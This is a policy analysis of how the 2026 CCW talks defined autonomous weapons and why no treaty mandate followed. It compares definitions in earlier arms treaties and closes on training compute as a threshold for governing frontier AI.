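The main sentence ends "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Every weapon involves a person at some point, if only to build it and switch it on, so sub-paragraph (a) has to specify which involvement counts. Under its first sentence, a system still meets the description if a person has only determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". Under its second, a system falls outside the description if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group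 of targets. The American directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in much the same way.

Brazil understood the exclusion to cover "fire-and-forget" missiles, which have existed for a long time and steer themselves to a target that a person has picked. Pakistan objected that armed forces usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" is a specific group, then the second sentence of the description excludes nearly everything the first covers. The ICRC had the same fear and asked for the wording "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each one. The Chair thought this would make the word "group" redundant, and Russia rejected it.

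The Chair's word order stayed, but on the last day the Chair recorded an understanding that gave Pakistan and the ICRC much of what they wanted. Under this understanding, a specific group is one that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the description still covers the system. Lawyers could cite this statement if the wording enters a treaty, but a government can dispute a chairperson's spoken remark more easily than a sentence it has adopted.

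Brazil had also pointed out that a munition might search for its assigned target for hours or even days, while conditions on the ground changed and the operator's original judgement went out of date. The Chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement" to what personnel had to determine. Singapore replied that nobody who launches a torpedo or missile at a moving target can specify exactly when it will hit. Britain made a similar point about mines and loitering munitions, and preferred "circumstances". The understandings that the Chair read out on the last day explained what a "specific group" was but did not mention timing.

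The Harpy shows how these provisions work together. It is covered when sent to attack whatever radars it finds in an area, because it chooses among them and its warhead can kill a radar crew. If its operators assign it one particular radar, the exclusion appears to apply, although the munition is physically identical. Although the main sentence describes capability, the exclusion depends on how people use the weapon in a particular attack, so an inspector could not tell whether a Harpy is covered just by examining it in a warehouse.

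The ship's gun is a harder case. It looks for a category of targets, incoming missiles, and chooses among them. It could presumably also shoot down a crewed aircraft, so it seems to be covered. The Czech Republic asked delegates to avoid readings that automatically included air and missile defences. Norway thought including them would do no harm, because they raise no particular concerns about human control. Norway's view depends on the duties being light or easy to meet for such guns, so it would not work for a treaty that banned everything it described.

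### A working characterization

Norway found the relation between the two sentences of sub-paragraph (a) "not entirely clear" but accepted this as constructive ambiguity that governments could address later. Ireland thought it futile to seek watertight wording before negotiations began. Pakistan noted that no CCW instrument had started with a perfect description of its subject, and that the paragraph by itself neither banned nor permitted anything. All three relied on the GGE's term "working characterization", and Norway and Pakistan also pointed to sub-paragraph (c), which leaves the description open to later understandings.

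States still thought the present wording mattered. Norway wanted to err on the side of breadth because it expected that narrowing the description later would be easier than widening it. Pakistan warned that a precise description at this stage could permanently exclude dangerous systems from a treaty. The states asking for tighter wording worried that a broad description would carry over into binding rules.

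Türkiye and Austria both joined consensus on the description but held opposite views of its purpose. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye said it accepted paragraph 25 as "descriptive" and the wider set of elements as a technical reference that created no new legal obligations. It also repeated its position that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument. Austria told the preparatory meeting for November's Review Conference that the agreed elements should now become the basis for negotiating such an instrument, although it was disappointed by changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute.

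## Whether the missing definition caused the autonomous weapons stalemate

The CCW's parties had a description of autonomous weapons by 4 September 2026. On 16 November they opened their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where they had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. If the lack of a definition had been the obstacle, they should then have been able to agree to negotiate one. But they ended the conference on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

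The missing definition may have been a real problem that took too long to solve. States opposed to new law may instead have used it as an excuse to delay, or it may have been a problem only because the consensus rule gives every state a veto.

### How the mandate weakened

Supporters of a treaty had first sought something much firmer. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new CCW protocol. Their proposal named no specific prohibitions and started from the elements agreed in September, including the description. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of the committee responsible, circulated a slower version, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a "draft protocol" (Løvold, 2026,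 *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Most of the bargaining at the conference took place in private. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the pro-treaty advocacy group Lex International, gives the fullest account of how the text changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
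| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

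The "framework protocol" lasted only a few hours. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what it was or how it would fit into the CCW. The confusion is understandable, since the CCW's protocols are supposed to contain the specific rules. A framework protocol might have added a second layer of general provisions and left the rules for another text.

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. The supporters had already given up the word "protocol", so even that version would not have committed anyone to a treaty. Jurist reports that the GGE will draft provisions in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

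Delegates also argued about whether the instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Løvold's account mentions no dispute about what an autonomous weapon is.

### What governments wanted

The number of states in favour of a treaty depends on how support is defined. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots' research team, Automated Decision Research, lists 130 states that had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. Some of them must be outside the CCW, which has 128 parties. Automated Decision Research also counted 76 states, 70 of them parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes those 98 more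 loosely, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

Russia had explained its position at a preparatory meeting in the week after the September agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said the position "remains unchanged". Russia held that existing humanitarian law fully covered weapons that use AI, saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

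At the same meeting, the United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year. Jurist reports that in November the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. Brazil had told the preparatory meeting that simply continuing the GGE's discussions was unacceptable, and Austria said that another round would settle nothing. France was willing to negotiate but would also accept another mandate if consensus required it.

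### The definition as a real obstacle

A government cannot easily judge what it would give up under a ban until it knows which of its weapons the ban would cover. The American delegate told the preparatory meeting that a characterization had "long eluded us", partly because the technology was advancing rapidly and partly because the wording had to avoid covering too much or too little. Norway, which wanted a treaty, said negotiators had needed a starting point and now had one.

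If this were the main explanation, though, some reluctant government should have become willing to negotiate after 4 September, or at least asked for more work on the description. Russia said nothing had changed. The United States and France each listed questions that still needed attention, and neither list included the description. The United States gave as examples how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons and when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. France also mentioned such reviews, along with testing, accountability and limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission.

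The treaty's supporters had not been waiting for a definition either. Automated Decision Research notes that the 76 states supported versions of the draft under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the GGE's last session. Governments were then still arguing about "functionally integrated" and whether to mention lethality. These states were prepared to start with an unfinished description and improve it during the negotiations.

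The missing definition may still have contributed to the stalemate. The GGE's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to elaborate the instrument itself, which the Swiss government called a "significant step forward". It would have been odd for states to take on that task if they could not describe the weapons concerned. The September agreement may therefore have made the November compromise possible, even though it could not produce a treaty mandate.

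### The definition as a means of delay

Some treaty supporters suspected that unsettled questions were serving as excuses. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that states should resolve the remaining issues in negotiations and not use them as a reason for further delay. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports a diplomat's complaint that military powers had imposed many obstacles. Russia and the United States, which had pressed for narrower wording in the description, also did the most to weaken the mandate.

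Other difficulties appeared once the description was settled. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) recounts that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the conference on its opening day. Later in the week, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Neither problem concerned definitions. Russia had other ways to stall, so even if it had used the definition to gain time, settling the definition would not have brought a treaty much closer.

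But this explanation doesn't fit well with what happened in September. Any state that valued the dispute for its own sake could have kept it going by refusing the description, and none did. The American delegate praised the result as "flexible and clear". China had proposed some of the most restrictive wording, yet it told the preparatory meeting that it supported the continued development of rules.

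Both sides also argued at length about wording. Automated Decision Research counted how often countries spoke at the GGE's March 2026 session. Russia spoke most often, but Austria and Brazil were also in the top five. Of the 26 most active countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

Russia and the United States may have opposed new binding rules while also wanting a narrow description of autonomous weapons in case such rules came anyway. A state in that position would argue sincerely about the wording and still refuse to negotiate after getting most of what it wanted.

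### The definition and the veto

Those 70 states are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties. If the CCW decided by majority vote instead of by consensus, they could have opened negotiations before September and settled the description during the talks. On 29 October, in a forum that does decide by vote, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold presents as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons.

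The consensus rule also made the definition harder to write. Every state had to accept each phrase, so a government with a small objection could block it as easily as one with a large objection. This helps to explain why a disagreement over a few words lasted so long when most states were ready to move on.

The consensus rule explains how a few governments could stop the talks, but not why they wanted to. Removing the veto would also have had a drawback. Singapore argued at the preparatory meeting that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions accepted a similar drawback when they left the CCW and wrote a treaty elsewhere. In 2026, South Africa, South Korea and India all warned against splitting the work on autonomous weapons between forums, although South Africa wanted a negotiating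 mandate and India wanted more deliberation.

### Agreement while nothing was at stake

The September agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, because states accepted the description when it required nothing of them. The GGE recommended the description's elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Panama, which wanted a treaty, said the elements were not binding, and Israel, which had resisted broad wording, said they did not prejudge the nature of any outcome. Italy thought the description broad enough for negotiators to refine later. Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, asked in a subtitle whether this was "consensus without agreement".

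Meanwhile, possible duties were being cut from the rest of the report. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites anonymous sources who said American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours of the September talks. They reportedly deleted phrases requiring these weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. At the preparatory meeting, Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba all regretted the loss of the references to predictability and reliability, which confirms the deletion but not who was responsible for it. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, summarised the result as the UN defining autonomous weapons but diluting control over them.

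Supporters of a treaty still thought the text was usable. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the text understated the GGE's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

September is therefore a poor test of whether states agree on what an autonomous weapon is. They have agreed on wording that imposes no obligations on them, and nobody yet knows whether they would accept the same wording in a ban. But if governments accept a description when it doesn't bind them and contest it when it does, their real disagreement is about the obligations. The GGE's next two years should provide a better test. If a draft prohibition appears and the same governments ask to exclude particular weapons from the description, they will be using the definition to bargain over their obligations. If they leave the description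 alone and oppose the prohibition directly, the wording was probably already good enough.

### How much one case can show

The 2026 talks show that an agreed description is not enough to start treaty negotiations. They can't show that a description is unnecessary, because nobody can know how the November conference would have gone without one. Ten weeks was also a short time for governments to reconsider positions they had held for years. Most of what is known about the last night comes from people who wanted a different result.

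Opposition to new binding law, which the veto made decisive, is still the best-supported explanation for what happened in November. It fits what Russia and the United States said and the words they fought over. The effect of the definition on the earlier years is much harder to judge. The GGE had only 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, and it also had to cover human control, risk reduction and accountability. The definition certainly took up some of that time, but there is no good way to tell whether agreeing on it sooner would have led to a treaty or to an earlier refusal.

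### What carries over to frontier AI

Negotiators on frontier AI could mistake agreement on words for agreement on duties. The United States and China might both accept a description of frontier AI in a joint declaration, but that would be little evidence that either would limit a training run. Discussing the definition together with the duties it triggers would expose any disagreement sooner. The governments that matter most are likely to be the most reluctant, as they were in Geneva. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement while those with the technology held back.

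Far fewer organisations can build a frontier model than can build an autonomous weapon, so a useful agreement could start with a few governments instead of 128. But because the leading developers are in the United States and China, their governments would have close to a veto under any voting rule.

The GGE also had no number to bargain over, because autonomy has no unit and there is no halfway point between "identify or select" and "identify and select". If one government wants a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and another wants 10²⁶, they can settle on 3 × 10²⁵. Training compute also doesn't depend on how somebody later uses the model, whereas the same Harpy can fall inside or outside the CCW description depending on the orders its crew gives it.

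A numerical threshold, however, makes it harder for governments to agree on a definition while disagreeing about what it covers. Governments that disagreed about networks of sensors could all accept "operating together" because each could interpret the phrase in its own way. If the parties agree on what to count, a planned training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ under any interpretation. States that object to the duty would therefore have to say so while negotiating the definition, and some might reject a number even if they would have accepted a vague phrase.

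The other large difference is speed. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said of the weapons talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Frontier AI moves faster still. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, it would double 24 times over a process as long as the CCW's twelve years of talks, growing almost 17 million-fold. The slow pace in Geneva did less damage to the weapons wording, because the Pentagon's 2012 phrase "select and engage" is still at the centre of the description that states accepted in 2026. A FLOP threshold chosen in 2012 to capture that year's largest models would now cover a vast number of ordinary ones.

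## How earlier arms treaties defined what they limited

Governments used several kinds of definition in treaties limiting other weapons, and in one important case used none. These treaties are old enough to show what happened when engineers found new methods or a party changed its aims.

### Nuclear weapons, with and without a definition

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its parties from making or acquiring nuclear weapons but does not define them. Shaker (2016), a history of the negotiations, recounts that an American draft of March 1966 left a blank after the words "nuclear weapons". The United States said that technical experts could write the definition later, but they never wrote one.

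American officials told their allies that the term meant bombs and warheads, not the missiles or aircraft that carry them. The Soviet Union saw this explanation and did not object. Shaker also cites Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at the US arms control agency, who thought a definition might have drawn attention to a Soviet concession over American nuclear arrangements in NATO. Leaving the term undefined may therefore have suited both governments.

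The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, defines a nuclear weapon in Article 5 as any device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" that has characteristics suited to war (*Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, 1967, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The negotiators removed an earlier draft's reference to military intentions.

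Brazil and Mexico disagreed over whether the Treaty of Tlatelolco allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers at the time hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives, and Article 18 permits peaceful explosions, even with devices similar to those in weapons, provided they comply with Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon. Brazil read this as permission to go ahead. Mexico's Alfonso García Robles, the treaty's main architect, answered that any such device would be a nuclear weapon under Article 5, so the permission would have no effect until someone invented a nuclear explosive that could not be used as a bomb. The Soviet Union gave Article 18 as one of its reasons for not signing the treaty's protocol for nuclear powers, which it finally signed in 1978.

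The NPT's drafters avoided this problem by also banning "other nuclear explosive devices". India and Brazil objected. India's delegate argued that Switzerland made no cars but would hardly give up the right to make them. The United States and the Soviet Union replied that the technology was the same whatever the purpose. India stayed out of the treaty, so the ban did not bind it when it exploded what it called a peaceful device in May 1974.

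The missing definition did little harm, partly because few objects come close to being nuclear weapons. The phrase about other devices dealt with the main doubtful case, and the two governments that wrote the text agreed on what they meant. Inspectors could also manage without a definition. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material, which a state needs before it can build a weapon, and plans its inspections around set quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. An AI treaty could use training compute in the same way. But frontier AI has no equivalent of the gap between a bomb and a reactor, because there is always a model only slightly less capable than the best.

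The NPT specifies which states may have nuclear weapons by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Britain had criticised a Soviet draft that referred only to states "possessing" nuclear weapons, because without a fixed date a government could build a bomb first and then join as a nuclear-weapon state.

Other undefined terms have caused much more trouble. Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, blame decades of contention largely on the treaty's "plethora of ambiguous provisions", including the one on peaceful purposes. The dispute over whether a nuclear power may station its bombs in an ally's territory continues, and Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, calls it intractable. Leaving a term undefined caused harm only where the main parties disagreed on its meaning.

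### Weapons defined by purpose

A ban on particular hardware can fail when someone finds another way to do the same thing. In 1899, states meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine without projectiles, by opening thousands of cylinders and letting the wind carry the gas to the enemy trenches.

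Later treaties defined what they banned by its purpose instead of describing the hardware. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans microbes and toxins, however they are made, "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes the same approach, which diplomats call the general purpose criterion. Its definition of a chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore use chlorine to disinfect water, but chlorine loaded into a bomb is a chemical weapon.

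In the autonomous weapons talks, Norway and Switzerland objected that a definition based on purpose lets a state describe its own intentions. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this problem by requiring that the "types and quantities" of a chemical be consistent with the stated purpose. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks could plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tonnes.

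The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these only determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. The ban is much wider. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was a chemical weapon under the convention even though the parties did not add agents of that type to the schedules until 2019. An AI treaty could separate the two duties in the same way, using a compute threshold for which models developers must declare and a broader description for what the treaty forbids.

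The list of permitted purposes has been the weak point in the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that the text clearly makes tear gas a chemical weapon unless its purpose is permitted, because it is a toxic chemical. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the convention does not define it. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid-based gas that killed more than 120 hostages, and governments disagreed about whether the convention allowed such chemicals. Even with a standing body that could settle the question, the parties took until 2021 to vote that using chemicals of this kind as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement.

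The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Clearer wording in the treaty would not have helped, because the programme was illegal on any reading.

### Limits in tons and inches

Among earlier arms treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used the definitions most similar to a compute threshold. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to end a race to build battleships, and they used numbers to define most of what they limited.

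| Type of ship | Largest ship allowed (tons) | Largest gun (inches) | Total allowed (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 35,000 | 16 | 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000, with exceptions | 8 | 135,000 each for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan |
| Cruisers and smaller ships | 10,000 | 8 | No limit |

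A warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. All five navies then built cruisers designed for about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and competed in these instead of capital ships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the total tonnage of British, American and Japanese cruisers and set separate limits for those with guns of up to 6.1 inches. Japan built large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, then replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaties lapsed.

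The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier excluded ships of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan designed a carrier of about 8,000 tons. The 1930 London Naval Treaty closed that gap by defining carriers by their function, regardless of size.

The parties also had to define how to measure a ship's tonnage. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No party had the right to weigh another's ships, and Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons while declaring 10,000. Drafters of a FLOP threshold would also have to decide what to count and how to check what others declare. If their count left out post-training, developers would have a reason to move work there.

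Even so, the limits on battleships largely held for more than a decade. Tonnage and gun size were good measures of what admirals feared, only a few states could build such ships, and a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. The limits ended because Japan no longer wanted them. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, was no longer bound after 1936, and then started building battleships with 18-inch guns.

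### Cluster munitions and a definition settled late

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. Article 2 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which British law reproduces in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), covers any conventional munition that is designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Apart from some specialised types such as smoke and air-defence munitions, a weapon escapes the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

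- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each of them weighs more than 4 kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to explode
- each has an electronic feature that makes it inert, for example when a battery runs down.

The French Ogre shell shows why the conditions are cumulative. It held 63 submunitions of 244 grams each, all with a self-destruct mechanism (Borrie 2009, *Unacceptable Harm*). A rule requiring only self-destruction might have allowed it, but the shell fails the conditions on both number and weight, and France withdrew it from service.

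Some governments wanted to permit any weapon with a failure rate below one per cent. Riordan, in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, reports the objection that such rates were measured in perfect test conditions and hardly ever held in combat, where submunitions land in trees or soft soil. The final text contains no failure rate, and inspectors can check most of its conditions by examining the weapon.

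Negotiators agreed on these details only in the last days. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) describes how 46 states met in Oslo in February 2007 and promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Nobody had defined unacceptable harm. By December 2007 the draft covered cluster munitions in general and had three spaces for exceptions. Negotiators had filled two with munitions that release no explosives. The third was still open, and a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to persuade the others to list it there.

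The Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) shows that a week after the final conference opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008, delegates still disagreed about whether to include the third exception. Costa Rica and Mexico proposed deleting it. Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary, and Finland doubted that limits on number or weight would suit future weapons. But the ICRC thought a minimum weight would "future-proof" the convention by stopping states from making up for the limit on numbers in other ways. The conference's president put forward a complete text on 28 May and allowed almost no further changes. On 30 May, 107 governments adopted the convention.

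Parties to the CCW were trying to define the same weapon during the same months. Borrie reports that their one-page draft had 40 square brackets marking disputed words, and more than 50 possible versions. Russia had told them in November 2007 that without an agreed definition, it was not sure the subject was ready for negotiation. It also rejected any new rules, as it later would in the talks on autonomous weapons.

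Cluster munitions were no easier to define, but the governments meeting in Dublin had a deadline and had already promised a ban, so they were negotiating only what it would cover. The draft rules also allowed a vote, which was feared by states that wanted to protect certain weapons from the ban. The drawback was that the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan did not join.

The parties have not amended the definition since. Lithuania left the convention in 2025 because it feared Russia and wanted the weapons available, so a different definition would not have kept it in.

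### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and new physical principles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It was precise about the technology its drafters knew. FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) gives a limit for one type of large radar: its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. A radar with an average power of 30,000 watts could therefore have an antenna of up to 100 square metres.

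The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was much vaguer about future technologies than about existing ones. Article II described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air or in space, and of mobile ones on land. But under a separate understanding, Agreed Statement D, specific limits on future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, would be "subject to discussion" and agreement. The texts left unclear whether a state could test a laser weapon in orbit before any such agreement.

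This mattered little until President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, launched in 1983 to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems and restricted only their deployment. The CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) gives the main argument for this permissive reading, that Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's other articles already covered future technology. John Rhinelander, who had worked on the treaty's text, defended the restrictive reading. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987), he argues that the word "currently" shows Article II was meant to include later systems.

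Paul Nitze, another of the treaty's negotiators, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, he called the legal question "ambiguous" and noted that in the original talks the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems while the Soviet Union resisted them. By 1985 the two governments had changed sides. Nitze also warned that narrow readings could backfire. The radar ceiling exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet government said its new radar at Krasnoyarsk was one. The United States could call the radar a violation only by reading the exemption in light of the whole treaty's purpose. The ceiling was a precise number, but its exemption depended on a radar's purpose, so it did not prevent a dispute. The Soviet government conceded in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

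Moscow, NATO allies and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, protested McFarlane's statement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, Secretary of State George Shultz announced within weeks that the United States would follow the restrictive reading in practice, although it considered the permissive one fully justified. The disagreement came up again at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

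In their 1987 conversation, Nitze and Rhinelander agreed that the real issue was what counted as a component of a missile defence. Nitze described an idea from the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov to list the new technologies and give each a threshold, like the one for radars, below which states could test freely. The two governments never adopted such thresholds. Their joint commission could discuss the treaty but could not rule on what the text meant.

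Statement D put off the hardest bargaining until the new technology existed. By then the United States had a programme to protect, and Reagan's officials planned to spend $26 billion on it over five years. An AI treaty clause that required talks about models "based on new methods" would carry the same risk, because the state that found the method first would have the least reason to agree to a limit.

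The United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew from the treaty in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1972). It left because it wanted a nationwide defence using interceptor missiles, which the treaty plainly forbade, and not because of the ambiguity.

### What made the definitions work

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons both define what they ban by purpose, using nearly the same criterion, but only the chemical one has inspectors and an organisation that can investigate. Syria still used chlorine as a weapon after joining the chemical convention in 2013, but investigators established what had happened. Definitions based on purpose seem to work well for new technology as long as somebody can check the facts and rule on doubtful cases.

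Numerical limits worked when they applied to something large, slow to build and close to what governments feared. States designed weapons that fell just outside these limits, but negotiators could close some of the gaps at a later conference, as the London treaty's changes show. The cluster munition talks suggest that parties can leave a detailed definition until last if they have already accepted the obligation. The parties to the ABM Treaty had accepted neither a definition of future systems nor a specific limit on them.

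These comparisons don't prove a rule, because each pair differs in more than one respect. For example, the CCW included military powers that stayed out of the Dublin talks, and chemical plants are easier to inspect than biological laboratories. The examples are also famous treaties that governments managed to conclude. Talks that collapsed over a definition left no treaty text to study, so a handful of successes probably makes the problem look easier than it is. The naval limits and the ABM Treaty ended because governments' interests changed, even though the treaties' central terms were still clear.

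## Measurements of how well training compute identifies frontier AI

Limits on naval tonnage held for more than a decade, partly because a ship's size closely tracked what admirals feared. Training compute suits an AI agreement only if it tracks what worries governments about as closely. Researchers have measured this relationship for several years. In December 2026, a leading developer disclosed that some of its best models had needed less compute than outsiders thought.

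### Estimating training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate of the compute that goes into pretraining a language model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict the next token, a computer multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The computer repeats this for every token in the training text.

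Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but about a third of California's 10²⁶. Of these two thresholds, only the European Union's would bring the model under a treaty.

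Many developers now build "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Only those parameters count in the formula. If each token used 50 billion of the 400 billion, the total would be 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but in practice a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 chips would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 42 days. A developer can check one method against the other, but an inspector who has seen only the building and its electricity bill has to use the second and guess what percentage of the maximum speed the chips achieved.

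### The case for compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect large training runs because the runs need a lot of hardware and power. Governments can deny people access to compute by restricting sales of advanced chips. Compute is also easy to measure as a number of operations.

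A developer also knows its training compute early, once it has chosen the size of the model and the training text. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, officials who review the state's definition of a frontier model must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated this is to determine, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it.

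Compute does well on the first two points, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can use such records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. The H100's built-in counters track operations, but its maker designed them for finding faults, and they are poorly protected against an owner who wants to falsify them. Tamper-resistant counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

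The remaining argument for compute is that it has tracked capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark covers the whole range, because old models fail nearly every question on the hardest ones and new models answer nearly every question on the easiest. But enough models had been tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks statistically. On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

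The researchers built the scale without any information about compute, yet a model's score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute. They described the relationship with an equation:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met this condition, and k averaged 0.168 across them. At that value, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Compute is therefore some indication of capability, provided b stays the same.

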